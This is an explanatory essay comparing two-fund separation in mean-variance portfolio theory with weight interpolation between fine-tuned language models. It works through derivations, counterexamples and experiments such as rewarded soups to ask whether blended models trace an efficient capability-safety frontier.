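# Does interpolating between two fine-tuned models trace an efficient trade-off between capability and safety? The comparison with two-fund separation

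## Blending portfolios and blending models: what is being compared

In portfolio theory, two-fund separation is the theorem that an investor can build every efficient portfolio by combining any two of them. A portfolio is efficient when no other offers more expected return without more risk, or less risk without a lower return. Engineers do something that looks similar with language models. They average the parameters of two versions of one model in a chosen proportion, which produces a new model whose behaviour often falls between the two. When one version is more skilled and the other less harmful, changing the proportion trades capability against safety.

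Two-fund separation proves that varying the mix of two efficient portfolios traces the best available trade-offs between risk and return. It is debatable whether interpolating between two fine-tuned models does the same for capability and safety. This matters to an engineer choosing the mixing weight, because the blended model may be the least harmful one possible at its level of capability, or it may merely be more harmful than one of the original models and less harmful than the other.

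### Portfolios

A portfolio divides a sum of money among assets. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, the article that started the field, described one by the fraction Xᵢ of the money in each asset i, with the fractions adding up to 1. Nobody knows an asset's return in advance, so Markowitz treated it as a random quantity. Its expected return is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its variance is the average squared distance from that expected value, and serves as the measure of risk. For a whole portfolio,

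E = Σᵢ Xᵢmᵢ and V = Σᵢ Σⱼ XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ

where mᵢ is the expected return of asset i, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of assets i and j, a number that is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together (σᵢᵢ is just the variance of asset i).

Blending affects expected return and variance differently. Suppose one asset has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20%, another has 4% and 10%, and their returns are uncorrelated. A portfolio with half the money in each has an expected return of 7%, the average of the two. Its variance is 0.0125, half the average of the two variances, because a good return on one asset often offsets a bad return on the other. Diversification works less well with sixty different railway shares, as Markowitz pointed out, because firms in one industry tend to have their bad years together.

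On a plot of E against V for every portfolio an investor could hold, the efficient portfolios form the frontier, which is one edge of the plotted region.

### Models

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, and even a modest model has billions. Developers first set them by pre-training the model on an enormous body of text. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning is a further, cheaper round of training that adapts the pre-trained model to a particular purpose. A checkpoint is a saved set of all the weights, usually those produced by one fine-tuning run.

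*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of fine-tuning. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The language model then trains to maximize its score minus a penalty, called the KL penalty, for drifting away from the answer probabilities of an earlier model, called the reference model. An engineer can use separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

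Improving a model's safety often reduces its capability. *SafeRI* (2026) compares ways of making a model that handles images and text safer. The original model averaged 86.56 on safety tests and 67.85 on general ability. Training on preference pairs with a method called DPO raised safety to 88.85 but lowered general ability to 44.95. An always-on adapter (a small set of added weights) scored 89.41 on safety and 60.44 on general ability. Few people would give up about 23 points of general ability for about two points of safety, as DPO required, but how much they would give up depends on what they want the model for.

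Each training run produces a model with one fixed balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, which *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes as a single operating point. The direct way to get a range of balances is to give the second objective an importance μ between 0 and 1, train a model on the mixed reward, and repeat this for each μ of interest. The resulting models' scores trace the retrained frontier. With steps of 0.1 in μ, this takes eleven runs for two objectives; with the same step size, five objectives take 1,001. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed training one checkpoint per objective and blending the checkpoints afterwards, which reduces these counts to two and five.

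The blending step is interpolation. From two checkpoints with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the engineer forms

θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

Blending the models takes one subtraction and one addition per weight, with no training. Testing a blend means running it on sample questions, which takes far less computation than a training run. λ is the proportion in which the weights mix, while μ is how much someone cares about the second objective, and the best λ for a given μ need not equal μ.

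There is evidence that blending can work as a shortcut. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers code-writing models trained separately against program checkers of varying strictness. The models solved about the same number of problems, but some failed by exceeding resource limits and others by giving wrong answers. Blending just two of the checkpoints reproduced the whole progression from one kind of failure to the other. This trade-off is between two kinds of bug, though, and blending may not work as well when the trade-off involves harm. Another shortcut, used by He et al., is to train a single model that takes the desired balance as part of its prompt.

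### The correspondences, and the weak one

| Portfolio theory | Model blending | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings: the fraction of money in each asset | Weights: the strength of each connection | Both are lists of numbers, so averaging them makes sense as arithmetic |
| Expected return | Capability | Suspect: return is linear in the holdings, capability is not linear in the weights |
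| Variance | Harm | Variance has an exact quadratic formula; harm has no known formula in the weights |
| Two funds | Two checkpoints | Each is a fixed list that the blend combines |
| Budget: holdings add up to 1 | Shared starting model | Blending preserves both, because the proportions add up to 1 |

In the last row, the shared starting model corresponds only partly to the investor's budget. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on models for finance and the Thai language, treats each checkpoint as the starting model plus an update. If the blending proportions add up to 1, the result contains the starting model exactly once, plus a weighted mix of the updates, just as a mix of two fully invested portfolios is fully invested. But the budget restricts what an investor can hold, whereas the shared starting model makes the averaging meaningful without restricting what weights a model could have.

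A toy case shows most clearly why averaging weights would need such help. A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second returns the input unchanged if the weights are (1, 1), and also if they are (−1, −1). Averaging the two sets gives (0, 0), and the network then returns zero for every input. *Model Merging*, a conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, has a slide for the natural reaction: "Averaging weights? That doesn't sound right." Portfolios don't have this problem with expected return, because the expected return of a half-and-half portfolio is always the average of the two originals.

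Real networks have the same problem at a much larger scale. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's behaviour, so two networks trained from different random starts have their units in unrelated orders. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that a shared pre-trained start largely avoids this, because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little and each unit keeps its role. They also state that the loss (a model's error, so lower is better) at the midpoint between two checkpoints exceeds the average of the two endpoint losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L is an upper limit on how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the checkpoints reduces this bound to a quarter. L is hard to know for a large network, so the bound is more useful for explaining why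 blending works than for predicting when it will.

Non-linearity alone therefore does not invalidate the comparison, but it means we have to measure a blend's capability and cannot calculate it as we would a portfolio's expected return.

### Closure, spanning and the chord

The statement that blends "trace the frontier" can mean several things. Sigman (2005), in *Fund theorems*, a set of university lecture notes, separates two of them for portfolios. Take two portfolios that each have the smallest variance for their expected return. Any mix of them again has the smallest variance for its own expected return, and varying the mix produces all such portfolios. Carried over to efficient options in general, these become:

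- Closure: a blend of two efficient options is itself efficient.
- Spanning: every efficient option is a blend of the same two.

A weaker claim, very common in work on models, is that blends score on or above the chord, the straight line joining the two checkpoints' scores on a graph of capability against safety. More exactly, on each objective the blend θ(λ) scores at least as high as the average of the endpoints' scores, weighted by 1−λ and λ. For models trained on rewards, Rame and colleagues use this as their definition of linear mode connectivity, the finding that performance stays high along the straight line between two checkpoints' weights. Song and Zheng use a looser definition, which only requires a blend to do about as well as the worse endpoint.

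Every blend can beat the chord even when closure and spanning both fail. Suppose a skilled checkpoint scores 80 on capability and 50 on safety, and a careful one scores 40 and 90. The midpoint of the chord is 60 and 70. The half-and-half blend scores 64 and 73, and the other blends beat the chord by similar margins. Now suppose a model trained from the same start on both objectives at once scores 70 and 80. The half-and-half blend is worse on both counts, so closure fails. If no other blend reaches 70 and 80 either, there is an efficient model that blending cannot produce, so spanning fails too.

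A mix of two portfolios can beat the chord between them without being on the efficient frontier. Its expected return is the weighted average of theirs, and its variance is never above the weighted average of their variances, so it does at least as well as the chord even when both portfolios are terrible. The chord is a low bar for models too, because an operator could match it on average by sending each question to one checkpoint or the other at random, without blending them.

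Closure is a much stronger property. With two objectives and scores that change continuously with λ, closure along the whole line between two checkpoints implies spanning for the part of the frontier between them, at least in terms of scores. This is because only one level of safety can be efficient at any given level of capability. The blends pass through every level of capability between the endpoints, so if they are all efficient, they must reach the efficient level of safety at each one. This result doesn't cover efficient models beyond the endpoints, and it fails with three objectives, where the frontier is typically a surface and a line of blends can only trace a curve on it.

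### What the axes measure, and efficient among what

"Capability" and "safety" each cover several different measurements. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) measures helpfulness by the score from a reward model, and harmlessness by the score from a separate cost model with its sign flipped. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) measure capability as accuracy on questions with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,840 unsafe prompts and had one automatic judge count harmful answers and another count refusals. The two judges' results did not agree. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions also sometimes answered the unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the harm judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, so a loss of capability was recorded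 as a loss of safety.

Scores on some axes barely change. In one experiment in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a toxic-language classifier measures harmlessness, and the model scored 0.999 out of 1 before training. The same experiment measures helpfulness by word count, capped at 120, so a model could score very well on both by writing 120 polite words about anything.

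Whether one model is better than another on both axes depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching an axis doesn't affect closure or spanning. But it can change whether a blend beats the chord. Suppose two checkpoints give harmful answers 1% and 16% of the time, and their midpoint blend does so 6% of the time. On a linear scale, the chord's midpoint is 8.5%, so the blend does better than the chord. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 4%, so the same blend does worse.

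Whether a portfolio or a model is efficient depends on the alternatives it is compared with. A portfolio is efficient among those an investor can form from a given list of assets, and adding an asset to the list can make it inefficient. For models, new alternatives can always be added. If halving the always-on adapter in the image-and-text model gave scores at the midpoint of the chord, about 88.0 for safety and 64.1 for general ability, neither endpoint would beat that blend on both measures. But the method *SafeRI* proposes, which intervenes selectively instead of all the time, would beat it on both, with scores of 88.88 and 67.64. The blend would therefore be efficient only if selective intervention were excluded and the comparison limited to blends of the two endpoints.

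Sometimes blending and an alternative method make different trade-offs, and neither is better on every measure. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a checkpoint that lost much of its skill at extracting answers from a given passage after training against an automatic judge. An equal blend with its parent checkpoint recovered 41% of the loss. Distillation, which here means further training on generated answers, recovered 84%, but the blend kept more of the gains from the judge's training. The result from one midpoint isn't enough to tell whether a blend closer to the parent would have matched distillation on both measures or fallen short.

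Rame and colleagues concede that the true frontier for real models is unknown, since a better starting model, training algorithm or dataset could always push it outward. They therefore define the attainable weights as those that a shared fine-tuning procedure can reach, and compare their blended models with the frontier formed by retrained models, holding everything else constant.

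## Why two funds suffice for a mean-variance investor, and when they do not

A mean-variance investor cares only about a portfolio's expected return and its variance. Two funds are enough because the portfolios with the smallest variance for their expected return all lie on one straight line in the space of possible holdings, and any two points determine a line.

### The derivation

Take n assets. Let w be the list of holdings, m the list of expected returns, **1** a list of n ones, and Σ the n-by-n table of covariances. In matrix notation the holdings add up to **1**'w, the expected return is m'w, and the variance is w'Σw, which is Markowitz's double sum in compact form. For a required expected return r, the problem is to

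minimise ½w'Σw subject to **1**'w = 1 and m'w = r.

The factor of ½ only simplifies the algebra. Holdings can be negative, which means the investor sells an asset short by borrowing it, selling it, and putting the proceeds into other assets.

The proof needs two technical assumptions, which Muller sets out in the survey *Modern Portfolio Theory*. The covariance matrix Σ must be positive definite, so that no combination of the risky assets is free of risk. The assets also can't all have the same expected return, because then there would be no trade-off between risk and return.

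Lagrange's method attaches a number, called a multiplier, to each constraint. With multipliers α and β, setting the derivative with respect to every holding to zero gives

Σw = α**1** + βm, so w = αΣ⁻¹**1** + βΣ⁻¹m.

Each entry of Σw is the covariance of one asset with the whole portfolio. At the minimum, then, an asset's covariance with the portfolio is a straight-line function of its expected return, the same function for every asset. Otherwise the investor could lower the variance by moving money between assets without changing the expected return.

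The two multipliers depend on r. To find them, define three numbers that depend only on the assets, A = **1**'Σ⁻¹**1**, B = **1**'Σ⁻¹m and C = m'Σ⁻¹m, and let D = AC − B², which is positive under the two assumptions. The constraints become αA + βB = 1 and αB + βC = r, with the solution

α = (C − Br)/D and β = (Ar − B)/D.

Both are linear in r. Substituting them into the formula for w gives

w(r) = a + br, where a = (CΣ⁻¹**1** − BΣ⁻¹m)/D and b = (AΣ⁻¹m − BΣ⁻¹**1**)/D.

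The list a is a portfolio with an expected return of zero. The entries of b add up to zero, so b is a set of trades, which together raise the expected return by one unit.

The portfolio w(r) has the smallest variance for its expected return. Any other portfolio with the same expected return is w(r) + d for some list of trades d with **1**'d = 0 and m'd = 0. Its variance is w'Σw + 2d'Σw + d'Σd. The middle term equals 2(αd'**1** + βd'm), which is zero, and the last term is positive, so the other portfolio has a higher variance.

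Now take two of these portfolios, with expected returns r₁ and r₂, and blend them:

(1−λ)w(r₁) + λw(r₂) = a + b[(1−λ)r₁ + λr₂].

The right-hand side is the minimum-variance portfolio for the blend's expected return. To reach any other target return r, the investor sets λ = (r − r₁)/(r₂ − r₁).

Only part of the line is efficient. The smallest variance for each expected return r is V(r) = (Ar² − 2Br + C)/D, a parabola with its lowest point at r = B/A. Below that point the investor could have more return with less variance, so the efficient portfolios are those with r of at least B/A. If two funds are both efficient, any blend with λ between 0 and 1 has an expected return between theirs and is also efficient, which is closure. Spanning also requires reaching the efficient portfolios whose expected returns lie outside that range. For those, λ must be below 0 or above 1, which means selling one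 fund short to buy more of the other.

Markowitz found the straight line geometrically, using three assets. Two of the holdings determine the third, so every portfolio is a point on a plane. Portfolios with equal expected returns form parallel lines, and portfolios with equal variances form ellipses around a common centre. The least risky portfolio on each line is the point where the line just touches an ellipse, and these points form another straight line, which Markowitz called the critical line. For more than three assets, later writers mostly presented the results as graphs until Merton (1972), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Efficient Portfolio Frontier*, derived the frontier explicitly and proved the separation result as a theorem about mutual funds.

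### Three assets

Suppose three uncorrelated assets each have a variance of 1 and have expected returns of 1, 2 and 3. Then A = 3, B = 6, C = 14 and D = 6, and the formulas reduce to

w(r) = (4/3 − r/2, 1/3, r/2 − 2/3) and V(r) = 1/3 + (r − 2)²/2.

The middle asset always gets a third of the money. To raise the expected return, the investor moves money from the first asset to the third.

| Portfolio | Holdings | Expected return | Variance |
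|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient at r = 2 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 0.333 |
| Efficient at r = 3 | (−1/6, 1/3, 5/6) | 3 | 0.833 |
| Half of each | (1/12, 1/3, 7/12) | 2.5 | 0.458 |

The half-and-half blend is w(2.5), so no portfolio with the same expected return has a lower variance. The chord between the two funds gives only an upper bound of 0.583 on the blend's variance. For an expected return of 4, λ must be 2, so the investor sells short one unit of the safer fund and holds two units of the riskier one.

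### Adding a riskless asset

Cash in an insured account has a known return, at least before inflation. Adding such an asset simplifies the theorem. Let it pay r_f for certain, and let w now list only the risky holdings. Whatever the investor doesn't put into risky assets goes into the riskless one, and a negative amount there means borrowing at r_f. This leaves a single constraint, that the risky holdings must earn the required return in excess of r_f:

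(m − r_f**1**)'w = r − r_f.

With one constraint there is one multiplier, and the solution is w = βΣ⁻¹(m − r_f**1**). Changing r changes only β, so it scales every risky holding by the same factor. Cautious and bold investors therefore hold the risky assets in the same proportions and differ only in how much they keep in cash or borrow. The two funds are the riskless asset and this fixed risky mix.

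Tobin proved this version in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* (1958) while trying to explain why anyone holds cash when bonds pay interest. He wanted to treat all the alternatives to cash as a single asset, and he could because the proportions among them don't depend on how much cash the investor keeps. He added that the argument only works if cash is riskless, and that without a riskless asset the trade-off between expected return and standard deviation is a hyperbola instead of a straight line.

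Sigman shows that when the assets are uncorrelated, each holding in the risky mix is proportional to the asset's excess return divided by its variance. With r_f = 0, the three assets above go into the fund in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3. The fund has an expected return of 7/3 and a variance of 7/18. An investor who wants an expected return of 2.5 borrows one dollar for every fourteen of their own and puts all fifteen into the fund. The resulting variance is 0.446, slightly below 0.458, the lowest possible without the riskless asset.

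Tobin's result holds even though he didn't allow negative holdings. If a set of non-negative risky holdings has the smallest variance for its excess return, then doubling every holding gives the smallest variance for twice the excess return, and the doubled holdings are still non-negative. The result can fail once the investor has no cash left and can't borrow.

### What the proof depends on

The derivation used a linear objective (expected return), a quadratic objective (variance) with a single matrix Σ, linear equality constraints, and no limit on how negative a holding can be. The derivative of a quadratic is linear, so the conditions for a minimum are linear equations. Their right-hand side changes in proportion to r, so the solution does too, and the efficient portfolios form a straight line.

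Two funds still suffice under some added constraints. If an investor must keep exactly a fifth of the money in railway shares, the solution has to satisfy one more linear equation but still has the form a + br, so two funds that both obey the rule are enough. If the investor also has a target for dividend income, which is linear in the holdings too, the solution depends on two numbers instead of one, and it takes three funds to produce all the best portfolios.

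Other changes are more serious. If the return were also quadratic in the holdings, with its own matrix, the efficient portfolios would generally lie on a curve. This possibility matters for model weights. In portfolio theory, the fragile assumption has usually been that investors can hold negative amounts of an asset. Merton (1977), in *On the Microeconomic Theory of Investment under Uncertainty*, explicitly lists among his conditions that investors can sell every security short without restriction and have full use of the proceeds. Many real investors can't do this, although efficient portfolios of many assets often require short sales.

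### Forbidding negative holdings

In the three-asset example, the first holding is 4/3 − r/2, which reaches zero at r = 8/3. Up to that point, a ban on short sales changes nothing. Beyond it, the formula gives a negative holding, so the investor has to leave the first asset out and mix the other two. The efficient portfolio becomes (0, 3 − r, r − 2), and the highest available expected return is 3, from putting everything into the third asset.

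The efficient set therefore has two straight pieces, one from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0, 1/3, 2/3) and another from there to (0, 0, 1). Blending the set's two endpoints equally gives (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), with an expected return of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. The efficient portfolio at that return is still (1/12, 1/3, 7/12), with a variance of 0.458. The blend is inefficient, so closure fails, although its variance is below the chord's 0.667 at the same return. The gap between the blends and the frontier is widest at an expected return of 2.75, where the blend's variance is 0.708 and the smallest possible is 0.625.

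Markowitz excluded short sales in 1952, so two-fund separation doesn't generally hold in the setting where he discovered the critical line. He described the efficient set, for any number of securities, as "a series of connected line segments". In his three-asset diagram, the portfolios an investor can hold fill a triangle. The efficient set follows the critical line until it meets an edge of the triangle, then follows that edge. The assets in use stay the same within each segment, so two-fund separation applies to those assets there. In this example, an investor would need only three funds, the two ends of the efficient set and the portfolio at the bend, as long as they mixed only neighbouring funds.

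With more assets there can be more bends. Sercu (2001), in *International Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing with Constraints on Borrowing and Shortselling*, shows that with n risky assets and a riskless one, satisfying every investor may take as many as n + 1 funds, which is as many funds as there are assets. The restriction removes the simple structure that let two funds stand in for all the assets, but Muller points out that computers can still find the efficient portfolios easily because the problem remains quadratic and convex.

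A switching point is a portfolio where the set of assets in use changes. The holdings bend there, but the frontier need not have a kink. In the example, variance rises by 2/3 per unit of expected return both just below and just above r = 8/3, so the frontier is smooth at that point. Its shape therefore doesn't reveal that blending portfolios from opposite sides of the bend is inefficient.

In *Short Sales Restrictions and Kinks on the Mean Variance Frontier*, Dybvig (1984) found that kinks do occur at switching points, but only at a portfolio in which all the assets have the same expected return, which suggests that they are rare. He reports that this contradicts both the traditional view that every switching point is a kink and Stephen Ross's claim that kinks never occur.

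The frontier has no kink at a switching point where the investor holds two assets with different expected returns. The investor can move a little money from one asset to the other, in either direction, and these trades trace a smooth curve of variance against expected return. The frontier touches this curve at the switching point and can't lie above it. Since the frontier is convex, a kink there would rise above the curve on one side. At r = 8/3 the investor holds assets with expected returns of 2 and 3, so there is no kink.

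The frontier has a kink if the expected returns are still 1, 2 and 3 but the variances are 1, 2 and 18, and the covariances are 1 between the first and second assets, 4 between the second and third, and 2 between the first and third. Without short sales, the efficient set runs from the first asset alone to the second alone, and then to the third alone. The slope of the frontier jumps from 2 to 4 at the second asset. The investor holds only that asset there, so no two assets can be traded in both directions. Equal expected returns don't guarantee a kink, but *A note on the kinks at the mean variance frontier* (1999) gives a sufficient condition.

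### Caring about more than mean and variance

Variance is a crude measure of risk. It penalizes returns far above the mean as much as returns equally far below it, and two portfolios can have the same mean and variance when only one of them carries a small chance of ruin. Economists usually start from a more general utility function u, which assigns a value to each level of final wealth. The investor picks the portfolio with the highest expected utility, and is risk-averse if u is concave, meaning each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

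Dybvig and Ross (2003) point out in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory* that an investor who trades off mean against variance over all possible gambles can't always prefer more money to less. A free lottery ticket with a very large prize can only make the holder richer, but its variance grows with the square of the prize, while its mean grows only in proportion to the prize. If the prize is large enough, an investor who dislikes variance at a fixed rate would turn the ticket down.

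Under Merton's 1977 definition, which does not use variance, a portfolio is efficient if it is the best choice for at least one investor who prefers more to less and is strictly risk-averse. The efficient set is usually larger than under the mean-variance definition, and in general no two funds generate it. Two-fund separation still holds if either returns or investors' preferences have a special form.

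In the best-known case, asset returns are jointly normal, so every portfolio's return is also normal and its mean and variance fix the whole distribution. The same reasoning applies to the wider family of elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. Every portfolio's return is then its mean plus its standard deviation times a random quantity that has the same distribution for all portfolios. If two portfolios have equal means, every risk-averse investor therefore prefers the one with the smaller standard deviation. Some elliptical distributions have much fatter tails than the normal, so extreme losses alone don't invalidate the theorem. It can fail when returns are skewed towards losses, and more so for some portfolios than others.

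Ross found a broader condition under which two funds suffice. Each asset's return must equal the return on some mix of the two funds plus noise that averages zero whatever the funds return. Any portfolio's return then has the same form. Replacing the portfolio with its mix of the two funds keeps the expected return and removes the noise, so no risk-averse investor is worse off. Dybvig and Ross note that for two funds this condition is also necessary for separation to hold for all risk-averse investors.

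Two funds can also suffice for almost any distribution of returns if we restrict investors' preferences instead. *The structure of investor preferences and asset returns* (Cass and Stiglitz, 1970) is the standard reference. Risk tolerance, defined as −u'/u'', measures how willing someone is to take a small gamble at a given level of wealth. If there is a riskless asset, two funds suffice for investors whose risk tolerance is linear in wealth, with the same slope for everyone. Exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utility all have linear risk tolerance, and with quadratic utility two funds suffice even without a riskless asset.

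Exponential utility shows why this can work. Let u(W) = −exp(−W/T), where T is the investor's risk tolerance, the same at every level of wealth. Let yⱼ be the money in risky asset j, and xⱼ its random return in excess of the riskless rate. At the best portfolio, every asset j satisfies

E[xⱼ exp(−Σₖ yₖxₖ/T)] = 0,

where Σₖ here denotes a sum over the risky assets. The amounts yₖ only appear divided by T. An investor with twice the risk tolerance therefore puts twice as much money into every risky asset, and the mix stays the same, however strange the distribution of returns. Lizyayev (2009), in *Stochastic Dominance*, uses substitutions of this kind for several families of utility functions. He nevertheless judges two-fund separation to be extremely restrictive and very unlikely to hold in practice. That seems right for investors in general, since nothing obliges a pension fund and a day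 trader to have risk tolerances that change with wealth at the same rate.

### Why the market portfolio may be inefficient

The market portfolio is the sum of all investors' holdings. In mean-variance theory, if all investors agree on m and Σ and face no restrictions, investor i holds a + brᵢ for some rᵢ. The average of these holdings, weighted by wealth, is a + br̄, where r̄ is the weighted average of the rᵢ, so the market portfolio is efficient by closure.

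The minimum condition Σw = α**1** + βm holds for every efficient portfolio. If the market portfolio is efficient, an asset's expected return is therefore a linear function of its covariance with the market. This relationship is the capital asset pricing model, which Dybvig and Ross still considered the most important model of its kind in 2003.

Lizyayev explains that this argument doesn't need two-fund separation, only a convex efficient set, meaning that a blend of any number of efficient portfolios is also efficient. One might hope that convexity holds for risk-averse investors in general, even where two funds don't suffice.

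Dybvig and Ross (1982), in *Portfolio Efficient Sets*, proved that it doesn't. Their counterexample had three assets and four possible states of the world, and it is possible to build one of that size with small whole numbers. Suppose the four states are equally likely and the assets P, Q and S all cost the same. They pay:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
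| Q | 2 | 0 | 16 | 10 |
| Half P, half Q | 1 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

No risk-averse investor would choose the half-and-half blend over S. The blend pays 1, 2, 11 or 13 with equal probability, while S pays 1, 2, 12 or 12. Both have the same average payoff, but S is less risky.

Yet P and Q are both efficient, because each is the best choice for some risk-averse investor. A portfolio is the best choice for such an investor if a dollar moved into any asset would add the same expected utility. We can check this by multiplying each asset's payoff in each state by the value of an extra dollar in that state, then adding up the results. Suppose one investor holds only P and values an extra dollar at 7, 6, 2 and 1 when wealth is 0, 4, 10 and 12. These values fall as wealth rises, so the investor is risk-averse. The totals for P, Q and S are all 56, so no trade would help. Suppose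 a second investor holds only Q and values an extra dollar at 8, 7, 6 and 5 when wealth is 0, 2, 10 and 16. This investor is also risk-averse, and no trade would help because the totals are all 154.

If these two investors have equal wealth and make up the whole market, the market portfolio is half P and half Q. S can exist as a contract that investors are free to trade, with a total supply of zero. Each investor has chosen as well as possible, but no risk-averse person would want to hold the market portfolio.

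A ban on short sales can cause the same failure among ordinary mean-variance investors. In the earlier three-asset example, if one investor holds (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and another of equal wealth holds (0, 0, 1), the market portfolio is the inefficient blend with a variance of 0.5.

The 1982 counterexample depends on having too few assets, since P, Q and S can't produce every pattern of payoffs over four states. Zhang (2008), in *Non-convex optimal portfolio sets and constant relative risk aversion*, found a counterexample that doesn't. In it, investors can buy a separate security for each state and so arrange any pattern of payoffs they can afford. Their tastes are also more conventional: each investor's aversion to gambling a given fraction of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are. The set of best portfolios can still fail to be convex. Zhang concludes that, without a strong assumption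 about the distribution of returns, economists can't test a model of such a market by checking whether the market portfolio is optimal, or by assuming that a single representative investor holds it.

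## The case that blended weights trace the frontier

The argument for blending starts from the experimental finding that averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of one model, in any proportion, usually produces a working model, even though a network's output is far from linear in its weights. Supporters also expect that if the two versions were trained on different rewards, the blends will be close to the best compromises that anyone could train. Rame and colleagues made the fullest statement of this view in 2023, and later work on a chatbot and on simulated traffic adds support.

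### Straight lines between networks

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied pairs of networks trained for the same objective. They made two copies of an image classifier with random starting weights and trained both on the same images, but in a different order and with different random distortions. They tested 30 evenly spaced blends of the two trained networks' weights and measured the error barrier, which is the highest error on the line between the two networks minus the average error of the endpoints. They counted a pair as linearly connected if the barrier was below 2%.

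Only the smallest network, a handwritten-digit reader called LeNet, passed. In all the larger networks, the two copies also started from identical weights, but the error of blends between them rose to the level of random guessing, so a shared start is not enough if it is random.

Next, Frankle and colleagues trained a single network for a while before copying it. The barrier disappeared once this shared training reached 1.5% to 3% of the full run for two networks that classify small images, and 16% to 20% for two that classify large ones. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To check, they gave the copies of the two small-image networks a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were practically the same, so the result depended on how far the network had developed before the split.

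Researchers had already found curved paths of constant error between networks trained from different random starts, so good networks are not isolated from each other. Finding a curved path requires a search, whereas any point on the straight line between two networks is a weighted average of their parameters.

Two models fine-tuned from the same language model share their pre-training, which makes up nearly all of their training. Rame and colleagues treat this shared pre-trained start as the main condition for blending. When they doubled the length of fine-tuning in two of their tasks, the blends still performed well.

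The classifier experiments aren't evidence about trade-offs, since both copies had the same objective and nearly the same error. The same is true of model soups, a method that Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022. It averages several models fine-tuned for one objective with different training settings, usually in equal shares, so that the result performs better on new data. Rame and colleagues cite a more suggestive result from other researchers, who averaged two models with different skills. One summarised English and the other translated English into French, and the blend had both skills and could summarise in French.

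### Rewarded soups and its two hypotheses

Rame and colleagues wanted to avoid settling the balance between objectives before training. People disagree about what a good answer is, and an engineer who fixes the balance in advance decides for all of them. Their method, rewarded soups, postpones the choice:

1. Fine-tune one copy of a pre-trained model on each reward.
2. Form a range of blends, test them on validation examples, and keep the one that scores best by the user's own standard.
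3. Run that blend as an ordinary single model.

They base the method on two statements, which they call working hypotheses. Let θᵢ be the checkpoint trained on reward Rᵢ, and let the proportions λᵢ be non-negative and add up to 1. Working Hypothesis 1 is that, for every reward R_k and every choice of proportions,

R_k(Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢR_k(θᵢ).

This is the chord condition. Working Hypothesis 2 is that the blends form a Pareto coverage set, a set of efficient models that includes one for every combination of scores on the frontier. Read strictly, the hypothesis asserts both closure and spanning.

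Unlike the portfolio theorem, Working Hypothesis 2 does not need proportions below 0 or above 1. An investor who can sell short can always raise the expected return further, so the efficient line never ends. But if each checkpoint is the best possible on its own reward, the frontier between the two rewards ends at those checkpoints.

The second hypothesis would make the method useful for anyone whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose a user cares about (1−μ)R₁ + μR₂, with both coefficients positive. The best model weights for this user must be efficient, because any change that raised one reward without lowering the other would also raise the sum. If the blends cover the frontier, one of them has the same scores as those best weights, so it is also best for this user. The user can find it by searching over λ. In an image-captioning experiment, simply setting λ = μ came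 close to the best blend.

The support for these hypotheses is mainly experimental. Rame and colleagues prove results only for simplified, quadratic rewards, and they point out that linear mode connectivity has no full theoretical guarantee.

### The experiments with LLaMA-7b

The language experiments used LLaMA-7b, a model with 7 billion weights, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each reward, Rame and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train a small adapter. They took the reward models from a public repository.

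Two of the tasks were to write one-sentence summaries, one of Reuters news articles and the other of Reddit posts. One reward model judged whether a summary was complete, and the other whether it was factual. Completeness and factuality can conflict, since a summary that covers more of the text has more chances to include an error. In both tasks, the blends scored above the chord.

For these tasks, Rame and colleagues also traced the retrained frontier and compared it with the curve of blends. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, with a smaller area being better. They made the same comparison for image captions, using two standard measures of word overlap with human-written captions.

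| Task | Area for blends | Area for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The areas are only comparable within a row. On Reuters, the blends' area is about 8% larger than retraining's. On Reddit it is about 1% smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance variation between training runs. For an engineer, this is impressive, because the blends needed two training runs and the retrained frontier needed many. Rame and colleagues also averaged scores over all values of μ and found that retraining needed far more than two runs to match the blends.

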